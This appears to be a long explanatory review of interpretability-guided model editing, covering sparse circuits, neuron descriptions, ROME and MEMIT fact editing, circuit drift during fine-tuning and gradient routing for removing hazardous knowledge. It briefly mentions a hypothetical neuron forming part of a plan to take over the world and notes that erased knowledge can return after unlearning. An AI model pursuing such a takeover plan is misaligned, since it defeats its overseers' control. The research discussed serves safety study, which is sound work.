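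Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to describe. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the weights to zero, including about 99% of those in their model for Python code. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the remaining weights form compact, readable circuits and that the model keeps some of its ability. They also describe a 2026 design by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output layer and loses less ability than a fully sparse model.

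This approach can't describe an existing dense model. Ordinary fine-tuning would also start to make many of the zero weights nonzero, because a weight can be zero and still have a nonzero gradient. Later training would need a mask to keep those weights at zero.

All of these tools describe what a network already does, which helps when changing or removing an existing behaviour. When teaching a new fact, there may be no component for it yet, and it is more useful to know which weights can be changed with little harm to what the network already does. Lin and colleagues trained memory-layer slots that ordinary text rarely used, without any description of what the slots contained.

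### What does a single weight do?

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description can capture when an individual weight matters. They looked at weights in the feed-forward layers of four small models, two sparse and two dense.

To test a weight, the researchers set it to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed at each position in a text. They gave a language model the positions that accounted for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side, and it proposed up to 100 short rules. A rule might pick out numbers between 200 and 210, or words that follow a quotation mark. Each rule was a small program, so they could apply it to any text.

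Two tests determine each rule's score. The first removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and the second removes it only where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If the loss rises by only 0.002 in the first test, keeping the weight where the rule applies recovers 80% of the effect. If the loss rises by 0.009 in the second, keeping the weight everywhere else recovers 10%. The score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, so the rule passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically, because a rule that applies everywhere would otherwise recover the whole effect and pass.

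To check that the rules did not merely fit one text, they divided each body of text into 12 parts. They wrote and selected the rules on one part, tested them on a second, and used the other ten for a stricter test that required a reliably high average score. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new part | Strict test on ten new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
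| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The summary of their paper gives the share of describable weights in sparse models as 12% to 31%, which matches none of these columns. On the strict test, the share is 10% to 15%. Either way, it is much higher than in the other models. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. On the strict test, the sparse one had about six times as many describable weights.

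Part of this gap may come from how much each weight affects the loss. Weights with a large effect were the easiest to describe, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them passed the strict test. The dense models had hardly any weights with a large effect. When thousands of weights contribute to the same function, removing one may have too small an effect to measure, even if the group's function is clear.

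Unlike SAEs, this test provides causal evidence about weights. Its rules cover ordinary training text as a whole, not just a chosen task. However, a rule shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so we can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the weight. Setting a weight to zero is also a much larger change than most updates make. And if either of two weights can do the same job, removing one has no effect, so testing them one at a time can make both look unimportant.

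Stored knowledge seems to have backups too. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, point out that knowledge often survives methods meant to erase it and can come back. They study this in two-layer networks, where a recent technique lets researchers read what the weights encode. If a behaviour disappears from a large model after an update, that doesn't prove the update targeted all the weights behind it.

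### Do most neurons have a single meaning?

Whole neurons may be easier to describe than single weights. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most neurons have one main meaning, which researchers had failed to recognise. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers, including Cammarata, took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face.

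Cammarata then examined GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In a preliminary check of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the figure was near 90%, though that check counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

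The definition of success matters far more than sampling error, which is only about four percentage points with 500 neurons. In the 2023 work described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron and then scored how well the explanation accounted for the neuron's activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Having one main meaning is a different standard, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* against treating the difference between the two sets of figures as a like-for-like improvement.

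Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that anyone could guarantee that a description is complete. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a representation of socks.

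His objection about completeness matters especially for updates. Cammarata allows that a neuron with one main meaning may have small offshoots, and updating its weights would affect those too. Someone relying on a label that fits the neuron's strongest responses could therefore miss the damage. The number of meanings found also depends on the method. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's responses into clusters. Without its refinement stage, the method found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

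Cammarata no longer describes neurons only by what activates them. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares them to control flow in a computer program, because a neuron often determines which signals pass through a region of the network. If he is right, predicting the effect of an update also requires knowing which signals each neuron lets through.

### Predicting what a change will do

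The gradient already predicts how small weight changes will affect the loss. In the six-weight network, with a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted fall in the loss is 0.21 and the actual fall is 0.19. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted fall is 2.1, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and can't be negative. A's weighted sum actually drops to 0, which changes the output from 2 to 0 and leaves the loss at 0.5.

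Predictions for language models can also be inaccurate for large changes. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory project on the model Gemma-2-2B, multiplied the change in a neuron by the gradient to estimate the change's effect. The estimates were good enough to find influential neurons, but they were too high for large changes because later layers and normalisation altered the result.

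A map of a network's internal connections might improve predictions of how a weight update will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether amplifying it will change behaviour, though it describes these results as preliminary. Amplifying a feature changes activations only while the model is running, so predicting the effect of a lasting change to the weights would need another step.

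### Reading the updates

One can study how a network's weights moved during training instead of examining the finished network. An early experiment did this for small three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers recorded how much each training example changed each weight, which took about 882 gigabytes of storage. At every step, they kept the 1,000 largest changes, about 0.13% of the tracked weights. For each weight, they looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that produced these changes. They had to analyze examples individually because whole batches showed no clear pattern.

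One neuron's weights changed sharply when the training text contained the word "war". The researchers tested the connection by removing the neuron, which changed 56% of the predictions in cases where the model predicted "war" before or after the removal. Typically, the model predicted "war" only after the removal, so the neuron seems to have suppressed that prediction. The neuron's activations on "war" looked no different from those of its neighbours, so the updates revealed a connection that the activations did not.

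However, removing the neuron also changed predictions of "film", "song" and "road", so its effect was not limited to one word. The method worked poorly in early layers, where removing one neuron affected 330 different words. The training record had indicated only eight of them.

A language model might be able to describe such changes directly. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained one, the Reader, to state in words what a weight update had taught another model. They used LoRA to teach separate copies of the language model Qwen3-14B one fact or one behaviour each, drawing on 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours. They then added each update to the weights of the Reader, which had started as another copy of Qwen3-14B, and trained it to describe what had changed.

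The question put to the Reader contained no hint of the topic, so any specific answer had to come from the update. To discourage made-up descriptions, some training examples used an empty update or random noise, and the correct response was to report that nothing had been learned.

The written descriptions are unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested the Reader on updates it had not seen in training, generating 100 descriptions of each and asking another language model to judge them. At least one of the 100 was right for only 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Even when one was right, someone who didn't already know the answer would have no way to pick it out.

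Even so, the Reader gets some information from the weights. On average, it gave each token of the correct description a probability about 13% higher with the matching update than with another of the same type. Chen and colleagues use this signal in MetaEdit, a method for making edits without generating any description. They write down the behaviour they want, such as refusing harmful requests, and compute which changes to the Reader's weights would make that description more likely. They then make the corresponding edits to the original model, which is possible because its weights match the Reader's.

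In one test, they used it to choose 0.5% of the rows in the model's weight matrices and removed them. The share of harmful requests the model refused rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When they described the opposite aim, it fell to 55.4%. The two edits moved refusals in opposite directions, which suggests that the description mattered and that the effect wasn't just general damage from removing weights. Another edit raised the score on BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, from 41.69% to 44.60%. None of these edits required training examples from the task.

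These effects are modest, and the signal behind them is still a gradient. It shows which changes would make a sentence more likely in the Reader, which is only indirect evidence about how the original model would behave. It also gives no account of what else an edit would change. (Having a language model write an update itself is a more ambitious use of the same idea.)

### Keeping the description current

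Every update can make the description that guided it less accurate. Suppose a feature's direction has rotated so that the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.9. An update along the old direction still has 90% of the intended effect on the feature, but its component perpendicular to the new direction is about 44% as long as the whole update and can affect other features.

What a neuron responds to can also change. Cammarata describes one that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself". If fine-tuning causes a similar change, a label assigned beforehand could fail to describe what the neuron does afterwards. Chen and colleagues' signal has a similar limit because they compute it for an update of size zero, so it is most accurate before the model has changed.

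Renewing a description can take a lot of computation. Anthropic's researchers said in 2024 that finding all the features in a model might take more computing power than training it, and Axios added that each model might need its own catalogue. Even for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 589,824 features. They came from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but have features that can write to several layers. If each feature writes to its own layer and every later one, as in the standard design, the transcoders have about 3.4 billion weights, more than 25 times as many as GPT-2 Small.

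Testing individual weights doesn't scale easily either. At one second per weight, a model with 7 billion weights would need more than 200 years of computation, though many machines could share the work. Producing the updates used to train the Imprint Reader took about 1.1 million training steps, 64 for each fact or behaviour, but each new edit then needs little more than a gradient. Cammarata expects AI agents to greatly reduce the resources needed to describe neurons, and he argues that each neuron becomes easier to understand as researchers describe more of those around it.

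Whether any of this is computationally practical depends on how long a description stays valid. If making one takes a tenth of the compute of a 50,000-step training run and it lasts for 1,000 steps, keeping it current would take five times as much compute as the training. Short corrections are a more realistic use, since a single description may be enough for a run as short as the 50 steps in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*.

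## Do updates aimed by interpretability work better than ordinary fine-tuning?

Correcting a single fact is one of the smallest changes anyone might want to make to a language model, so it became an early test for targeted updates. Researchers usually look first for the parts of the trained model responsible for a behaviour (localisation), then change only those parts. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists more than 200 papers on locating parts of language models and intervening on them. Some of the resulting updates work well, but there is little evidence that they work because localisation found the right place.

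### Tracing and rewriting one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They started with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the language model GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". To find where the model retrieves the answer, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, they left the prompt unchanged and recorded all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they kept the same noise but restored the original activation at one token and one layer. If this brought "Seattle" back, that activation carried information about the fact.

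Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more to the recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

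ROME changes the second weight matrix, W, of one such feed-forward layer. It treats the matrix as a memory that converts a key k, the activations entering the matrix, into a value Wk. The key for the Space Needle, k\*, is an average over short texts that end with its name. To find the new value v\*, gradient descent adjusts the layer's output instead of any weights, until the model answers "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is then

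W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the layer should give and the one it gives now. C measures how strongly ordinary text drives each activation and each pair of activations together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Of all the weight changes that make the layer map k\* exactly to v\*, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the values for ordinary text.

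Suppose a layer has two incoming activations and one output, k\* is (1, 1), and the output for k\* has to rise by 1. Over ordinary text, the squares of the first activation add up to 9, the squares of the second add up to 1, and the products of the two sum to zero. ROME then raises the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.9. The squared changes to the layer's output on ordinary text add up to 9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.9. Raising both weights by 0.5 would also raise the output for k\* by 1, but the squared changes would add up to 2.5.

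The edit changes only one matrix, which in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights. Within that matrix, the edit is usually dense, like a rank-1 LoRA update.

To test such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The table shows their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The first two scores are the percentage of cases where the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the correct one. The last is the percentage where it still gives the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects.

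| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, small changes only | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to similar subjects or failed to carry it over to paraphrases, while ROME did well on both. But this was a weak form of fine-tuning that trained one layer on one statement, with no paraphrases and no facts about similar subjects to keep the answers about them unchanged. We can't tell from this comparison how ROME would do against well-prepared fine-tuning of the whole model.

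ROME also edits a fact in only one direction, while a person would understand both directions as the same fact. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle," so changing both takes two edits.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME inserts one fact at a time. The same group's next method, MEMIT, calculates a change for many facts together and spreads it over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEMIT handles about 100 times as many edits as other approaches, and *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that it handles up to 10,000 facts.

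MEMIT relaxes ROME's requirement that the new value be exact. If the columns of K are the new keys and those of R are the missing parts of their values, the change to a layer is

Δ = RKᵀ (C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Like ROME's C, C₀ is an average over ordinary text, but it is multiplied by a factor λ. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, λ sets how strongly the method favours old associations over new ones. If C₀ equals the C of the two-activation example, the weights rise by only about 0.05 and 0.47, and the output rises by 0.53 instead of 1. The disturbance to ordinary text falls from 0.9 to about 0.25. A smaller λ would bring the output closer to its target but disturb ordinary text more.

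*AlphaEdit* (2024) makes protecting old knowledge a strict condition. It confines the weight change Δ to the null space of the old keys, the directions those keys don't use. For a matrix K₀ of old keys, this means ΔK₀ = 0, so the layer gives exactly the same values for them as before. This applies the layer-by-layer form of gradient projection to factual editing, and it has the same weakness. In the two-activation example, ordinary text uses both activations, so no change would be allowed. Large layers have more directions, but the old keys may use almost all of them slightly, and then a practical method has to treat weakly used directions as unused. The guarantee also covers only keys like those in the sample.

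Small side effects can build up over repeated edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, the edits increasingly affected facts about similar subjects. The model also forgot earlier edits, though with MEMIT it forgot only about a third as many as with ROME. MEMIT inserted new facts less reliably, as we would expect from a formula that trades accuracy on the new fact for less disturbance. Both methods eventually caused catastrophic forgetting.

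The damage can extend beyond facts. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues, who found harm to models' general abilities after editing and proposed to remedy it with regularisation, a penalty on the size or form of the change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on a two-layer model trained for the purpose. Causal tracing pointed mainly to the first feed-forward layer, which the experiments edited.

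### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where models store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for individual facts. If tracing is a good guide to where to edit, an edit should work better in layers where restoring the activations recovers more of the right answer's probability.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured a layer's tracing effect as the share of the probability lost to noise that restoring the layer recovered. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0 and restoring a layer brings it back to 0.46, that layer's effect is 0.5. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

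The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing. In layer 6, the default for ROME, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there, with a correlation of −0.13.

One reason for the low figure is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. An edit to the subject's name in the last layer comes too late, because no later attention can carry it to the end of the prompt. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the layer then accounted for only 58.5% of the variation, which left more to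 explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

The clearest positive result came from an artificial task in which the model was trained to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject's name, as in tracing. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using each fact's tracing result to choose the layer.

Tracing still helped researchers find a generally good region to edit. It drew attention to feed-forward layers and to the last token of the subject, where ROME's edits work better on average, but it didn't identify which layer to change for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues studied short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights, and they caution that other kinds of knowledge or larger models might behave differently.

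### Why another layer can be a better place

Tracing measures where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing requires a place where a change will alter the answer with little effect on anything else. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a later layer can outweigh an earlier layer's output, and an earlier layer can change what later layers receive. Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

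Suppose two layers contribute to the model's answer about the Space Needle, and "Seattle" has a score of 6, nearly all of it from layer 1. To make the model answer "Paris" instead, we could add 7 to the score for "Paris" in either layer. In layer 1, the key for another Seattle landmark has a cosine of 0.9 with the key for the Space Needle. In layer 2, the cosine is only 0.1. If the keys have the same length and we don't compensate for the overlap, an edit in layer 1 also adds 6.3 to "Paris" for the other landmark, which is enough to make that answer wrong. An edit in layer 2 adds only 0.7, so layer 2 is the better place to edit even though it contributes little to the original answer.

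Similarly, in the six-weight network, changing the weights into A could correct an error caused by a change to the weight from A to the output. Finding the cause of an error is useful if the goal is to restore the network exactly as it was. If the goal is a different answer with few side effects, the best weights to change depend on what else uses them.

### Training only the components behind correct reasoning

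Facts have short answers, so it is clear which output to trace, but mathematical reasoning runs over many tokens, and a mistake at any point can make the final answer wrong. *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, first looks for the token where the reasoning goes wrong and then for the components that could have prevented the mistake.

The method starts with pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. For each problem, the model writes one solution by always choosing its most likely next token, then samples more until it has both a correct and an incorrect one.

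A method that Prakash and colleagues call branching finds the decisive token, the one that changes whether the final answer is correct. It feeds the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and lets it finish each one in its usual way. This is better than the simpler method of taking the first place where the two solutions differ, which may be a harmless comma. In their example, a problem about 67 pupils, the model reaches the right answer if it continues "6 girls were absent, but" with "the" and a wrong one if it continues with "no".

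The next stage searches for components that favour "the" over "no". These components are neurons in the feed-forward layers and the query, key and value parts of attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses and what it copies from them. Each component has a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the component's output by 1 + m, so a value of 1 doubles it. Training adjusts only the mask values to widen the gap between the two tokens' scores, and a penalty on the sum of the mask values keeps most of them at zero. The mask shows which components help when amplified, but not what they compute.

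Finally, up to 50 steps of gradient descent change only the weights of the chosen components. The loss is again the gap between the right and wrong tokens. Prakash and colleagues tested the model on separate validation problems during training and kept the version that scored best.

The experiments used four instruction-trained models and GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each problem by changing its details. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test problems each model solved. The training data came from the branching method. The scores for chosen components and for all components are averages over three runs.

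| Model | Share of components chosen | Before training | Chosen components trained | All components trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |

### Did choosing the components help?

All four models improved, by up to 11.4 points when only the chosen components were trained. But training all components on the same pairs of tokens worked about as well. Training all components scored higher in five of eight comparisons across the two ways of finding the decisive token, though most of the differences were about the size of the variation between runs. The largest difference was in Gemma-2-2B with the simpler way of finding the token, where training all components gave 50.2% and training only the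 chosen ones gave 44.0%.

Finding the right token made a more consistent difference. The branching method beat the simpler one in every model, with or without a mask restricting the update. This suggests that much of the benefit came from choosing what to train on, which makes the training signal more selective.

The comparison with LoRA is harder to interpret. LoRA did better on two models and worse on two, but it learned from ordinary training problems instead of the pairs of tokens. With the same data as the other method, its results might have been different. They also depended heavily on the learning rate. On Gemma-2-9B, LoRA reached 85.0% at a rate of 0.00003 but only 66.8% at 0.00005, which is lower than the model scored before training.

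A mask could still be worthwhile if it protected the model's other abilities. Prakash and colleagues tested this with four sets of questions on science, the humanities, general knowledge and common misconceptions. With the simpler data, training all components of Gemma-2-9B lowered its general-knowledge score by 4.0 points, while training only the chosen ones lowered it by 0.4. With the branching data, no score fell by more than 0.6 points with or without the mask, so the better data left little damage for the mask to prevent.

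The small percentages in the table also make the updates look sparser than they were, because a neuron and a whole part of an attention head each count as one component. In Gemma-2-9B, the mask included on average about 337 query heads, 194 key heads, 135 value heads and 649 neurons. The model has 672 query heads, according to its published dimensions, so about half of them could change. Each head part has about 900,000 weights, while a neuron has about 11,000. The selected components therefore contain roughly 7% of the model's weights, about 40 times the share the table suggests.

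### Circuits can move during training

Any method that chooses components beforehand assumes that the same components will still be the right ones later in training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this by mapping circuits repeatedly while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. (This is a different group from the one behind the Imprint Reader.)

They treated each weight matrix of an attention head or feed-forward layer as one component. To measure how much a connection between two components mattered, they replaced the signal passing along it with the signal from a different input and recorded the change in the output. Their main measure, circuit distance, adds up how much these effects changed during training. If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards, the distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8,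 before it is scaled to make tasks comparable.

The circuits changed on every task, even when the model had answered all the training examples correctly at the start. Attention components changed more than feed-forward ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because attention handles skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, while feed-forward layers hold factual knowledge that is harder to change. Part of the difference might come from the measure, which adds up changes over connections, because there are many more attention components than feed-forward ones.

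Suppose a model uses components B₁ and B₂ for a task before training, but unrestricted training would have made it use A₁ and A₂ instead. If we decide what to freeze by mapping which components the task uses before training, we freeze A₁ and A₂ and block the better solution. The model must then be trained to solve the task with B₁ and B₂, even if other tasks also need them.

The map may also be uncertain from the start. To check stability, Chen and colleagues mapped the same circuit from two random samples of the task's examples and compared how the maps ranked the connections. For the attention part of the arithmetic circuit, the correlation was only 0.45, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the apparent movement could therefore be measurement error. Measuring the distance between maps made from two such samples in an unchanged model would help to estimate how much.

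### Located components against random ones

Chen and colleagues tested whether localisation improves training by comparing three kinds of supervised fine-tuning: training the whole model, training 800 components from the circuit, and training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices. All three also included training on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to preserve the model's existing ability to answer them.

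On arithmetic, training only the located components worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training random ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that having fewer weights to train makes the problem easier, whichever weights they are. Changing the number of components from 500 to 4,000 made little difference. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% with located components and between 72% and 75% with random ones.

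They also tried to remove an ability from the model, either answering questions about hazardous biology or continuing a repeated pattern. In the table, "removed" is the percentage of wrong answers on the unwanted task, and "kept" is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Task to remove | Components trained | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| Biology | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
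| Biology | Located | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated patterns | All | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Repeated patterns | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Repeated patterns | Located | 95.5 | 36.7 |

Located components had a small advantage over random ones in biology and almost none for repeated patterns. This fits the idea that maps last longer for factual knowledge, although two tasks and a two-point difference are weak evidence. That idea would also explain why localisation looks better in research on facts than in research on reasoning.

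Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, mapped the resulting circuit, then started again and trained only the components in that circuit. On arithmetic, this worked better than training components chosen from the original map or at random. The result supports their view that the original map was out of date, but the method requires a full training run first, as did the experiment in which Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the weights that had changed.

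Gradients may offer some of this foresight with less computation. One of the circuit-mapping methods tested estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the change in its signal by the gradient. On arithmetic, training the components it selected gave a circuit distance of 1.27, compared with 1.42 and 1.55 for two other methods of finding the circuit. This makes sense because gradient descent follows the gradient, at least for the first step. But a small distance doesn't show that training worked, since a model that learned nothing would have a distance of zero. Accuracy on arithmetic was 73% for the gradient method and 71% and 74% for the others, so it had no clear advantage. On a task about choosing the right pronoun, it led with 91%, against 88% and 84%.

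These results aren't conclusive about localisation. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 throughout, although updates to fewer weights often need a higher one. Their account of arithmetic also seems inconsistent, because they state in the main text that fine-tuning never raised accuracy above its starting level but list a gain of 32.6 points for the whole model in an appendix. They trained for ten passes through the data, so a map might hold up better over the 50 steps in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*.

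### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of localisation needs random components as a control, matched to the located ones in number and type. Type matters because a part of an attention head in Gemma-2-9B has about 85 times as many weights as a neuron. Nearly all the model's components are neurons, so training a purely random set of the same size would update far fewer weights than training the located components did. A stricter control would use components located for a different task. If training those worked as well, the improvement would not depend on having found the right circuit.

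The test should also include full fine-tuning on the same examples with the same loss, and the learning rate should be tuned separately for each method. Since a method that learns less usually forgets less, the comparison should be between models that have improved equally on the new task. Full fine-tuning should also be allowed ordinary protections against forgetting, such as mixing in old examples.

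Finally, researchers should measure side effects on abilities that were not used in training or in choosing the components. These should include general knowledge and tasks similar to the new one. Meng and colleagues found that an older set of test questions detected little of the damage from editing, because the unrelated facts it tested were too different from the edited ones. The table shows how fully three of the studies met these conditions.

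| Control | Meng and colleagues | *Constructive Circuit Amplification* | *Navigating by Old Maps* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random components of equal number and type | No, but they tried every layer | No | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning on the same data | No, one layer only | Yes | Yes |
| Learning rate tuned for each method | Not reported in the main comparison | Yes | No |
| Abilities left out of training | Similar subjects and fluency | Four sets of general questions | No, OpenBookQA was in the loss |

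The comparison should also include the computation used to find the components to update. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, training the mask that selects them can take up to 50 passes through the paired examples. Each of the 50 weight updates that follow also uses all of those examples, so unless the mask settles early, finding the components takes about as much computation as the training it is meant to improve.

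## Can learning be confined to chosen weights while the network is being trained?

Localisation means searching for the right weights after a network has learned something. Developers can instead decide beforehand where a kind of knowledge should go. For example, they might reserve some neurons for biology and let biology texts change only those neurons' weights. They then don't need to search for the biology weights, and deleting those weights should remove the network's knowledge of biology while leaving most other knowledge intact.

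In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a general method for confining learning to chosen weights during training. They argue that developers may not need to understand a whole network if they can control a few properties that matter for safety, such as where it stores hazardous knowledge. Some researchers call this aim selective modularity, because only the selected abilities get their own module and the rest of the network learns as usual.

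### How gradient routing works

The method has five steps, the last of them optional:

1. Divide the network into regions, for example by adding extra neurons to some layers.
2. Label as much of the training data as possible and assign each label a region.
3. Run each example forward through the network and compute the loss.
4. On the backward pass, multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the example's label, so that the example changes only its assigned region.
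5. After training, delete any region whose abilities are unwanted.

Here the mask varies with the label, whereas *Constructive Circuit Amplification* used the same mask for every example. An unlabelled example normally gets no mask, so training on it can change every region.

A small example network has five weights, all equal to 1, and no activation functions. One weight leads from the input to a shared unit, which feeds two further units, A and B. The output is the sum of their contributions. We reserve B for biology and use the rest for general knowledge. For a biology example with an input of 1 and a target of 3, A and B contribute 1 each, so the output is 2 and the error signal at the output is −1. The table shows the gradients under three rules. The last row gives the output if we take one step with a learning rate of 0.1 and then delete B.

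| Weight | No mask | Mask on A's activation | Mask on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to shared unit | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Shared unit to A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A to output | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shared unit to B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B to output | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output after deleting B | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1 |

Before the step, deleting B would have left an output of 1. Without a mask, the network therefore stores much of what it learns about biology outside B.

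Cloud and colleagues masked activations. When A is masked, its value still goes forward to the output, but no gradient comes back through it, so the weight into A does not change. The weight from A to the output still changes, because its gradient is A's activation times the output's error signal, and the mask removes neither. The shared weight gets only half its proper gradient, because the path through A is blocked.

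In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead compute the whole gradient and then set the entries for protected weights to zero. The remaining entries are all correct, and nothing outside B changes, except that with Adam a protected weight can still drift for a few steps, only because of earlier examples that were allowed to change it.

### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tried to split the internal code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Their autoencoder compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Gradients from images of digits 0 to 4 could flow only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from images of digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers encouraged each half to specialise.

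To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder trained on the bottom half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This result is stronger than it may seem, because an autoencoder trained only on one set of five digits normally encodes enough to reconstruct the other five.

The researchers then removed a topic from a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. About a fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Training on selected tokens from those stories mainly updated a set of added neurons, which the researchers deleted at the end. A few steps of training on other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

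Data filtering, which means training from scratch without the unwanted text, protected best against relearning when every forest story had a label. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of data routed.

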